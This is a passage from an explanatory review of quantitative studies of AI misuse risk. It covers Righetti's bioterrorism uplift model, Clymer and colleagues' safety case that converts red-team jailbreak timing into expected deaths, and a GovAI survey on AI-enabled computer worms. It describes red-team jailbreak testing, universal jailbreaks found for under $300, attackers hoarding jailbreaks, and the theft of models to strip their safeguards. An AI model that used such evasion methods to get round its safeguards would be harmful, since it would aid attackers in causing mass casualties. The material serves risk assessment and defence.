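The effect that the trial would measure triples the risk. The rest of the increase depends on assumptions about motives and about people who weren't in the trial, which no laboratory trial can test. The last step adds 0.45 points, nearly half of the increase, but only because it comes last. If people became twice as likely to try but AI gave them no help in the laboratory, the risk would rise by less than 0.04 points, since hardly any of them would succeed. Righetti also stresses this interaction. In his sensitivity analysis, expected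 deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success of STEM graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise.

The second test, on attack plans, has no visible effect on the numbers. Righetti leaves the estimate of operational success unchanged, arguing that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help people plan, but it would also get people of more ordinary ability through the laboratory stage, and they would be worse at everything else than the exceptional few who can complete that stage today. This argument is reasonable, but it means the model doesn't show how much a good or bad result on the planning test should matter.

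In this scenario, STEM graduates account for about three fifths of the risk and the biologists for only about a fifth, compared with three quarters in the baseline. Whether AI makes much difference therefore depends on whether it helps beginners. In Active Site's trial, a rough 95% interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from a 10-percentage-point decrease to a 7-point increase. On that evidence, mid-2025 models hadn't reached Righetti's threshold of a 10-point increase.

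He considers a second scenario in which AI or another tool designs a virus that a majority of expert judges think could rival COVID-19. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and an epidemic's death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, with an upper bound of 100 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, from about 1.0% to 1.3% (0.17% to 14.6%). Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year (4,000 to 985,000), which his summary rounds to 50,000. Most of the extra harm comes from the worst epidemics becoming deadlier.

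Righetti converts deaths into dollars at $8.75 million each, a figure based on American government practice. The 12,000 extra deaths a year in the main scenario come to about $100 billion, and the 50,000 in the scenario with virus discovery to about $440 billion. He says the first amount is enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Both amounts may be too low, because they use medians. Under a lognormal assumption, the mean is about 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and about 58,000 in the main scenario, and the difference would be worth over $400 billion.

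GovAI's web page for Righetti's report has a different, possibly older abstract, with an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damage. People who quote the study may be using either version.

### What the reviewers thought

Between March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. They were advised to spend about five hours on it. Each expert received $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. Participants gave a range for every parameter, saw the model's result for those ranges, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from the model's. They also saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

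| Median, with 90% interval; all before mitigation | Baseline | Laboratory and planning help | With virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti: yearly chance | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| All 11 reviewers: yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | |
| Six experts only: yearly chance | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
| Righetti: deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
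| All 11 reviewers: deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | |
| Six experts only: deaths a year | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

The reviewers' intervals are medians of the individual answers at each percentile, so they show how unsure a typical reviewer was, not how much the reviewers disagreed. Some individual ranges didn't overlap.

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this agreement is weaker support because they had read his reasoning and numbers, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen. He acknowledges this risk of anchoring and points to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel as a check, since its members gave their forecasts without seeing his. That check is also limited, because he co-authored the panel study and used its answers as one source for several of his parameters. He says he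 didn't know the panel's overall 0.3% baseline when he arrived at 0.15%, and suggests that the panel's figure is higher partly because it includes laboratory accidents.

The medians, which come from only six experts, also seem inconsistent. Between the baseline and the main scenario, the median estimate of the chance of an epidemic triples, but the median estimate of expected deaths rises by only 40%. Nothing in the scenario makes an epidemic less deadly, so the mismatch probably comes from comparing medians of separate questions, as with the panel.

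The reviewers' written comments show more clearly where they disagree. One thought AI might increase biological threats more than others believed. Another didn't think AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all. Several weren't convinced that operational success was a useful parameter, and one couldn't work out how to estimate it for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, because laboratory and operational success were "too intertwined". Several also expected a biologist's attack to be much deadlier than a STEM graduate's, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in one comment, but the model uses the same distribution of deaths for every attacker. If those reviewers are right, the main scenario overstates the harm from AI, because most of the attackers AI adds are novices.

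### Where the uncertainty comes from

The share of people who would attempt an attack is the least certain parameter in the probability calculation. For biologists, the top of Righetti's 90% interval for this share is 100 times the bottom. The ratio is 10 for the number of biologists and for their laboratory success, 4 for the chance of an epidemic and 2.5 for operational success. If the parameters are independent and roughly lognormal, the share who would attempt an attack accounts for about 60% of the variance in the logarithm of the biologists' risk. The death toll of an epidemic adds as much uncertainty to expected deaths, because its interval also spans a factor of 100.

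Righetti estimates the willingness figure in several ways, and the results differ widely. Past cases of people seeking biological or similar weapons suggest about 0.01 per million a year for STEM graduates. A comparison with plots to kill American presidents suggests 0.1. The panel's answers for STEM graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and he suspects that some respondents misread the question. Public records omit many plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. For ricin, a poison, they show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend such an attack.

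If the same rates hold for everybody in each group, including the great majority who would fail, Righetti's figures imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, about three quarters of them by people without a STEM degree. It's hard to tell from public information whether that's plausible, and Righetti thinks governments with access to private records could judge it better.

His appendix gives a much lower rate than the model uses, one person in a billion a year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The model's rate for STEM graduates, about one in 33 million, is above that range. The appendix may describe an earlier version of the model. If the rate is one in a billion for everyone except the biologists, and doubles in the AI scenario as before, AI raises the risk from 0.12% to 0.28%. This is slightly more than double, instead of a sevenfold increase, because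 the millions of novices AI helps would almost never attempt an attack.

The people who want to kill at random may not be the people who could learn to make a virus. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-30s without particular expertise or resources, and asks whether someone like that would choose a bioweapon if he could. Four of Righetti's reviewers thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalized, and two thought the opposite. Righetti assumes that biologists are more likely than others to attempt a biological attack, because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success.

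Experts were also split on whether any known virus design could start an epidemic, with most of the panel's answers near one end of the scale or the other. An average of 20% doesn't show this split. Righetti guesses that a release has about a 40% chance of becoming an epidemic if such designs exist and close to zero if they don't. Whether they exist doesn't depend on the attacker, so the true risk from known viruses is probably either well above or well below his estimate.

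### What the model leaves out

The calculation excludes states, organized groups with more than five members, chemical weapons, accidents and agents that don't spread from person to person. Righetti therefore suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach his thresholds.

The model leaves out non-contagious agents on the grounds that attacks with them would generally kill far fewer people than an epidemic. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and reaching 1,000 expected deaths would take more than ten attacks a year that each killed over 100 people. He names one exception, a large anthrax attack, which could kill as many people as a pandemic but would probably be beyond a lone attacker.

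He leaves out larger groups because they can plausibly succeed already, so AI would add less. The evidence for this is mixed. In the same twelve-expert assessment that gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of success, "somewhat capable groups" got only 40% to 50%. If that's right, AI could still double such a group's chance of success, and a group with money and trained staff might do far more damage than one person. The size of this omitted risk can't be estimated from the model's six parameters.

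### What mitigations would change

Righetti's scenarios exclude mitigations so that decision-makers can judge what mitigations are worth. He names several that he says can reduce risk substantially, including classifiers, removing dangerous material from training data and restricting who can use a model. He also says that better, mandatory screening by DNA suppliers would lower operational success, one of his parameters.

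The panel's median expert thought that only 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the necessary genetic material even without mandatory screening. Righetti summarizes the survey's answers on this as 1% to 10%. The 1% figure presumably assumes mandatory screening, in which case the panel expected screening to cut success roughly tenfold. Righetti gives the survey little weight here because it asked about all STEM graduates, not the few who could do the laboratory work, and he doesn't carry the difference through to his totals.

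Because the model multiplies its inputs together, anyone can calculate the effect of a mitigation of a given strength. The strengths in the next table are invented. The starting point is 1.13% rather than Righetti's 1.05% because it is recalculated from the main scenario's central values.

| Invented mitigation | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13% |
| Safeguards on models remove half of AI's gain in laboratory success | 0.66% |
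| They also remove half of the rise in willingness | 0.54% |
| Screening halves operational success for everyone, with no safeguards on models | 0.56% |
| Screening and both effects of safeguards together | 0.27% |
| Safeguards cancel every effect of AI | 0.15% |

Expected deaths would fall in the same proportion, so halving operational success would reduce Righetti's estimate from 14,000 deaths a year to 7,000. Halving the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, for instance through faster quarantine, would have the same effect.

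Safeguards on AI models can at best return the risk to the baseline of 0.15%, because they don't affect a biologist who never needed AI. Screening also hinders that biologist, and halving operational success would cut the baseline itself to about 0.08%.

To replace the invented percentages with real ones, a developer needs to know how much a particular safeguard lowers laboratory success for different kinds of user. A classifier that stops a casual user within minutes may only delay someone prepared to spend six months on the project. By the panel's figures, these persistent people account for most of the novices who succeed without AI.

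## A safety case that turns safeguard tests into a risk number

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues described how a developer could measure how much its safeguards slow an attacker and convert that delay into expected annual harm, measured in deaths or dollars. They worked at Redwood Research, MATS, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The developer, the assistant and the risk figures in their paper are hypothetical.

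Clymer and colleagues present their argument as a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence, whose definition Google DeepMind adopts in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues drew up one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Clymer and colleagues assume that tests have ruled out this argument by showing that the assistant gives attackers real help when its safeguards are off, so their case depends on the safeguards.

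### Turning "high risk" into a number

According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), emerging legislation increasingly treats AI companies' published safety frameworks as a way to hold the companies to account. These frameworks often describe risk in words such as "high", which developers can't compare with a test result. The developer in the safety case therefore assigns a number to each level of risk, such as expected deaths a year, and picks a threshold, T, that the safeguarded assistant must stay below. The aim is to make a dangerous model with safeguards no riskier than a less capable model without them.

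Clymer and colleagues give no value for T and no method for choosing one. They also word the central claim in two ways, saying in one place that the assistant doesn't "pose" risk above T and in another that it doesn't "increase" risk by more than T. Their formulas match the second wording, so T limits the harm that one assistant adds to the baseline. The residual risk, which includes the baseline, could be far above T even if the assistant passes.

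### The attacker and the tests

The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one specific route. The text mostly doesn't specify the route, although the definitions under the formulas mention "PPP synthesis", which presumably means making potential pandemic pathogens. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant adds no significant risk in any other way. That could be difficult for biology, since trained biologists account for about a fifth of the risk in Righetti's main AI scenario.

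The hypothetical developer uses refusal training and classifiers. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account, and the developer reports the worst cases to the police. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks. Real developers use similar combinations. For example, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring among the safeguards for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5.

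To test these safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need at each stage. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each red team member's results form a curve that relates the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent evading safeguards.

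Bans would interrupt this test, so testers keep their accounts. When the system would have banned a tester, it shows a notice and adds time to the tester's score. The developer sets the size of this penalty using results from a second red team, which tries to get past the identity checks, and input from experts, who account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

With daily updates, a tester who finds a jailbreak could go through the whole list of requests before the next update. But the paper's hypothetical experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer updates the system after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

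The overall procedure follows the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also wants third parties to gather or review the evidence. Clymer and colleagues add a numerical test for the final decision.

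Most published tests of safeguards don't measure time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems it tested. Such rates measure how often an attack works but not "at what cost", as *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026) puts it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes closer to what the safety case needs. For certain kinds of request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

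The time to the first successful jailbreak isn't enough to calculate risk. Suppose it is ten hours. If the same jailbreak works for every later request, ten hours is a tiny part of a six-month project. If every answer takes another ten hours, 90 answers take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. The safety case needs the whole curve to distinguish these two situations.

### The uplift model

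Clymer and colleagues calculate the added harm with what they call an uplift model. For any scenario, the expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) is the distribution of attempt lengths. The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of all lengths.

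The developer needs three versions of p(t): p_none without the assistant, p_pre with the assistant but no safeguards, and p_post with safeguards on. The harm that the safeguarded assistant adds is then:

U = R_post − R_none

The third version comes from the red-team results through this equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, so r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. An attacker with r answers is assumed to have made the same progress with or without safeguards.

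(The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none. Taken literally, it would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one, so this is evidently a misprint.)

| Input | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|
| E(r), time lost to safeguards | Red-team tests, adjusted and extrapolated |
| p_pre(t), success without safeguards | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
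| Q, requests per day | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
| p_none(t), success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| f(t), time attackers would spend | Expert judgement |
| a and D, attempts and damage | Expert judgement |
| T, the threshold | The developer's choice |

Experiments with people could improve some of these judgements. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on measuring uplift in users' abilities. Active Site's trial did something close to this, but it gives success rates for only one length of time, and the formula requires rates for attempts lasting from two weeks to a year or more.

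The same formulas also cover measures taken outside AI companies. For example, better public health could lower D, and DNA screening could lower both p_none and p_pre.

### One pass through the calculation

The paper's text gives no values for a, D or T and refers readers to an interactive website for the settings behind its main chart. The example below uses the paper's two-week minimum for success and three requests a day, along with Righetti's estimate that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles.

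The remaining inputs are invented. There are ten attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and T is 500 added deaths a year. The red team loses one day for every three answers, so the 90 answers that would take a month without safeguards take two months with them. An attacker therefore has the same chance of success after eight months with safeguards as after four months without them.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success: no assistant | Success: safeguards off | Success: safeguards on |
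|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 months | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 12.5% | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 12.5% | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.325% | 2.35% | 0.675% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 325 | 2,350 | 675 |
| Deaths added by the assistant | | | 2,025 | 350 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 2,025 expected deaths a year, about four times T. With safeguards, it adds 350, which is below T, so the developer can release it. The residual risk is 675 deaths a year. The one in eight attackers who persist for eight months account for 71% of the added deaths.

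The result depends heavily on inputs that the red team can't measure. If the experts estimate 15 attempts a year instead of ten, the assistant adds 525 deaths and fails, even though its safeguards are just as strong. If experts are anywhere near as unsure about how many novices would try as Righetti is about biologists, their estimate of that number will often determine whether an assistant passes.

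The risk also depends on how the delay varies between attackers. Suppose one attacker in ten gets a working jailbreak immediately, while the other nine face the original delay. The average delay falls by only a tenth, but the added deaths rise from 350 to about 520, which is above T. A developer that uses only the average delay would miss this increase, so it needs to keep the full distribution of the testers' results.

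The formulas can also give an absurd answer when safeguards are very strong. If every answer takes a full day to get, a month's requests take four months, and expected deaths with the assistant fall to 150 a year, 175 fewer than without it. The cause is an assumption that novices keep making the same requests however long it takes. Real novices would presumably give up on the assistant and use other tools, so a developer should never let p_post fall below p_none.

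Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that all of them can be made conservative, meaning that errors would overstate the risk. For instance, the model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through time, so it ignores attackers deterred by the threat of a police report. But the model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, which can understate the risk. Righetti expects AI to make novices twice as likely to try, and doubling the attempts only in the scenario with the safeguarded assistant would raise the added deaths in the example from 350 to 1,025. To be conservative, the developer would have to estimate the number of attempts separately for each scenario or use a high value. Clymer and colleagues warn that too many cautious choices would make the evaluation "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

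Even if the result is below T, it is still unclear how confident anyone should be in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes stating a probability that the main claim is true. Besides the comparison with T, Clymer and colleagues' case has ten lowest-level claims, including that the requests are representative and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. One false claim wouldn't necessarily push the risk above T, especially if other inputs were cautious, but the uplift model's risk estimate doesn't account for the chance that some of these claims are false.

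### Whether paid testers resemble attackers

A red team could be worse than real attackers at evading safeguards because it is less motivated. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors wouldn't own shares in the company, because they might then profit from a favourable result. They would have at least the money, tools and information that a novice would have, and could attempt the requests in any order, including the easiest first. They would also see a score for each answer they submit, which a real attacker wouldn't.

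These conditions make it plausible that the average tester is better at evading safeguards than the average novice. It's less clear that a small team can match the best of a very large number of users, any of whom might find a jailbreak and share it. Clymer and colleagues recognize this and would keep testing after release, with a public bounty programme and a budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets.

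Recent results show why a single round of tests isn't enough. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tried about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks on four leading models in 2026. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, but the test excluded attacks that adapt to a model's refusals. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with cyberattacks when given a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests.

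Testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under $300 in usage fees per jailbreak. That fee is about 1% of the safety case's $30,000 limit for a novice, but it excludes the cost of the testers' expertise.

Weak safeguards at one company also affect another company's safety case. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. Clymer and colleagues' formula counts those other models as part of the baseline. If ten equally helpful assistants are available, removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Each developer could then correctly claim to add less than T, even if the ten together add far more.

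### When a working jailbreak spreads

Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release, so the developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, keeps testing during deployment, and corrects any rise in risk within a month, before the risk exceeds T. If better safeguards don't work, the developer restricts access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attempts start at random times. Once the jailbreak appears, each attacker continues from the progress they have already made, but at the speed of someone using the assistant without safeguards. In their example, it takes three months for the yearly rate of harm to exceed T, because attackers still need time to do the work. A one-month response is therefore fast enough. (The printed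 pseudocode appears to count progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the simulation behind the chart did the same, it would overstate the risk.)

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month starts only when it notices the rising risk, so in this example it has two months to notice. That should be easy if people post the jailbreak on social media, and much harder if it circulates in a small private group. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that attackers have reason to hold back strong jailbreaks, because using them makes them easier to discover and patch. This mostly concerns sophisticated attackers, since a jailbreak that nobody shares does not help novices as a group.

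The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try an attack, or when, but news of a working jailbreak might attract people who had been waiting for one. Users can also save answers, so restricting access after a month doesn't remove the help they already have. Clymer and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day, but a user who expects to lose access has a reason to ask for more.

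They chose one month arbitrarily, as a stand-in for however long a developer needs. The approach does not suit attacks that take only a few days or a handful of requests, because the harm could occur before anyone responds. They leave such attacks as an open problem. Some cyberattacks presumably belong in this group, so the method seems better suited to assessing risk from long laboratory projects than cyber risk in general.

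### Real cases since 2025

The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible path, which developers will need to adapt. Since then, no developer or institute appears to have published a misuse safety case of this form with its own values for attempts, damage, evasion time and T.

The closest example is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which reports pre-release tests of how much a model helped with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. The model met or approached some of the preset thresholds for material uplift, most notably in the radiological domain. The developer then trained it on examples of the problem requests and updated its content moderation, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test. This compares results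 before and after mitigation, but the thresholds apply to scores on written plans that nobody carried out, so the result can't be converted into expected deaths without further assumptions.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that a full safety case requires deep risk modelling, and proposes a more modest minimum standard instead. Under this standard, models must resist known and easily found jailbreaks by using defences that several companies already have in place. A model that meets it isn't necessarily secure, and the standard doesn't include an estimate of harm.

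Anthropic has published a pilot safety case on the risk that a model might itself sabotage people's work, but it doesn't cover misuse by novices. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker describes this report as the first from a leading developer that could reasonably be called a safety case for this kind of risk. Anthropic has committed to similar reports for future models that advance the frontier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives dollar figures for cyber misuse, but it uses preset multipliers for different release conditions instead of a measured delay.

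## GovAI's expert survey on AI-enabled computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next without further work by the attacker. It can reach victims the attacker has never heard of, whereas the losses from an ordinary intrusion are limited because the attacker has to break into each victim's network separately. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, with the number doubling roughly every 1.2 hours until a researcher found a way to stop it.

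In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much AI could add to the risk from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They think the WannaCry worm cost about $1 billion and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine a month later, about $10 billion. A US government review of other large cyberattacks put the costliest at $760 million.

Both worms relied on exploits, code that takes advantage of flaws in software. The US National Security Agency had developed them, and a group of hackers leaked them in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploits" for those that work on widely used software, require no mistake by the victim and give the attacker extensive control. They argue that developing elite exploits is much harder than all the other work of making a worm. Individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and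 2005, before better security made this too difficult for them. If AI could supply the exploits, some individual hackers would probably start launching worms again.

### What respondents had to assume

GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts replied, although two of the experts answered only a shorter version. A second wave in December and January drew 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Participants were paid an average of about $700. They also received a 16-page background paper that left out the authors' estimates, so they couldn't anchor on them. They had no chance to discuss their answers.

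The baseline scenario assumes no further improvement in AI. In the other scenario, a study at the end of 2025 shows that frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. "Moderately skilled" means an individual professional who can spend up to $10,000 on an operation, and the survey put their number at 10,000 to 100,000 worldwide. As in Righetti's biology model, a hypothetical test result defines the capability. Respondents also had to assume that the models have open weights and no safeguards, so the main forecasts describe risk before mitigation.

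Damage means economic losses to infected firms and to their suppliers, customers and consumers. It includes lost revenue and the cost of cleaning up or replacing computers, but not political effects or harm to health.

### The historical worms

Halstead and Righetti estimate how often such attacks happen from a reference class of past events, which they took from a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. The dataset has 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, four of which damaged data. They don't trust its older cost figures. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the cost of a single worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

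They therefore rely on the two data-damaging worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya. Two attacks in that time imply about a 13% chance each year of a worm that costs at least $1 billion, and expected damage of roughly $1 billion a year.

The survey's main question was about worms that cost at least $10 billion, of which there are even fewer past examples. NotPetya is the only candidate, and it may not qualify. An academic study of eight affected companies and their business customers implies losses of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. Halstead and Righetti get about $17 billion when they adjust that figure for victims the study left out, but only $2.6 billion when they start from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national cost. There has therefore been either one such attack since 2009, a rate of about 6% a year, or none.

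A worst-case worm could do much more damage than WannaCry or NotPetya did. WannaCry contained a switch that let a researcher halt it, and NotPetya's makers meant to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think each could have cost around $100 billion in 2017 without those limits. The insurer Lloyd's estimated costs of $85 billion to $193 billion for three hypothetical worms. Because security has improved, Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper bound today.

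### Forecasts with and without the AI capability

The table gives the median forecasts from the first wave. The baseline probabilities are calculated from the 3.5-fold and threefold increases that Halstead and Righetti report.

| Median forecast for 2026 | Baseline | With the AI capability, before mitigation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
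| Superforecasters: same question | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Experts: expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| Superforecasters: same question | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

Halstead and Righetti describe the rise in damages as two- to fivefold. The experts and superforecasters give similar ratios, but in both scenarios the experts think a very costly worm is more than twice as likely as the superforecasters do.

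The baseline damages are about ten times what would be expected from history, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. Much of the excess probably comes from extreme outcomes. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total, so it could account for most of the $10 billion baseline. Damage in that range would also be at least six times Halstead and Righetti's upper bound for a single worm. The $33 billion and $67 billion figures come from the same kind of question and are probably inflated in the same way, so the ratios are more credible than the dollar amounts.

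Halstead and Righetti also combined the forecasts of a $10 billion attack with their own range for its cost, $10 billion to $100 billion. For the baseline, the median estimate of expected annual damage from the first major attack is $2.4 billion for the experts (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). These medians are much closer to the historical figure, although the top of each interval is many times the bottom, about 25 times for the experts and 70 times for the superforecasters.

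### Who would release a worm

The paper also includes a risk model. For each of five classes of attacker, it multiplies the chance that the class could make a damaging worm by the chance that at least one member would want to release it. The model combines the five results into the probability of a first major attack, then multiplies that probability by the damage the attack would cause. The model excludes later attacks because the first could lead to either better security or copycat attacks.

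In the model, the AI capability raises expected damage by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti say that their own estimates usually agree with those of the experts and superforecasters to within a factor of ten. Even within that range, the groups can disagree widely about who is dangerous, as the second wave's median estimates of willingness show.

| Chance that at least one would release a worm in a year, if able | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
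|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal groups and similar teams | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Nearly everyone thinks that the most capable states could already make such a worm, so estimates of their willingness to use one matter a lot. The baseline chance that one of these states attacks in a given year is about 3% using Halstead and Righetti's figures and 32% using the experts'. Combining the median inputs for all five classes gives a yearly chance of a major attack of about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. The historical rate is 13%, between Halstead and Righetti's figure and the superforecasters'. Halstead and Righetti's simulations use full distributions rather than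 medians, so their results will differ somewhat from these.

The experts' medians in this wave come from only four people. Their estimate of 32% a year for the most capable states would mean about one attack every three years, but the 26 years of data include only one such case, NotPetya. Individual answers varied even more than the medians. In both groups, estimates of willingness ranged from near zero to over 60% for every class of attacker.

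The model also assumes that either every attacker in a class can make a worm or none can. This assumption fits the AI scenario poorly. If 25% of even 10,000 professional hackers could develop elite exploits, that would be 2,500 people, and only one of them would need to be able and willing to do the rest. Righetti's biology model avoids this problem by counting capable people. Halstead and Righetti concede that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

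They may also understate AI's effect if they assume it helps only with exploits. As they point out, an AI system that can write exploits would probably be good at the other programming too.

### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

Experts in the first wave were also asked how two policies would change the risk of a $10 billion attack, compared with releasing the model's weights without safeguards. Under the first policy, companies keep their models proprietary, train them to refuse requests for exploits, protect them against jailbreaks, and secure the weights against moderate theft attempts by individual hackers. Under the second, the public gets only this protected version for four months, while four large software companies and three vetted security organizations use an unrestricted one. The weights then become public.

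The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk. Some respondents expected only a small effect, and there was no consensus on which policy was better.

Respondents thought that safeguards would mainly stop hobbyists and individual professionals, and that more capable attackers would get past them. Many worried that such attackers could steal a model, strip out its protections and sell exploits to others. Some doubted that defences against jailbreaks would be very effective. Safeguards also hinder defenders, who need to find the flaws that attackers exploit so they can fix them, because a company can't easily tell a security researcher from a criminal.

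The main objection to the four-month head start was that it might be too short to fix everything an unrestricted model finds. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users install 90% of fixes for widely used software within two weeks to three months of release. Four months could therefore be enough for flaws that defenders find and fix quickly, but not for ones they find late. Halstead and Righetti expect a further benefit after 6 to 12 months, as companies release new software already checked with AI, but by then attackers would have had the open model for months.

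Halstead and Righetti chart the risk under each policy relative to unrestricted release, but they don't convert it into a probability or an amount of damage after mitigation. If one accepts the medians, a policy that halved the risk would lower the experts' forecast from 41% to about 20% and the superforecasters' from 15% to 7.5%, both still above the baseline. Returning to the baseline would take a reduction of about 71% for the experts and 67% for the superforecasters.

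Even then, the result would be only a rough guide. As with the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic panel, it would combine medians from separate questions, and respondents had no test results for the safeguards they were judging.

### A forecast for a year that is nearly over

The medians for the $10 billion question come from at most eight experts and 13 superforecasters, so replacing one or two respondents could have changed them noticeably. GovAI recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the results as order-of-magnitude guides.

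The 41% and 15% estimates assumed a study result at the end of 2025 and an unrestricted model that anyone could download, so they were not forecasts of what would happen in 2026. According to the body of the report, the median expert expected AI to reach the capability in 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2030. The report's summary gives 2031 and 2029.

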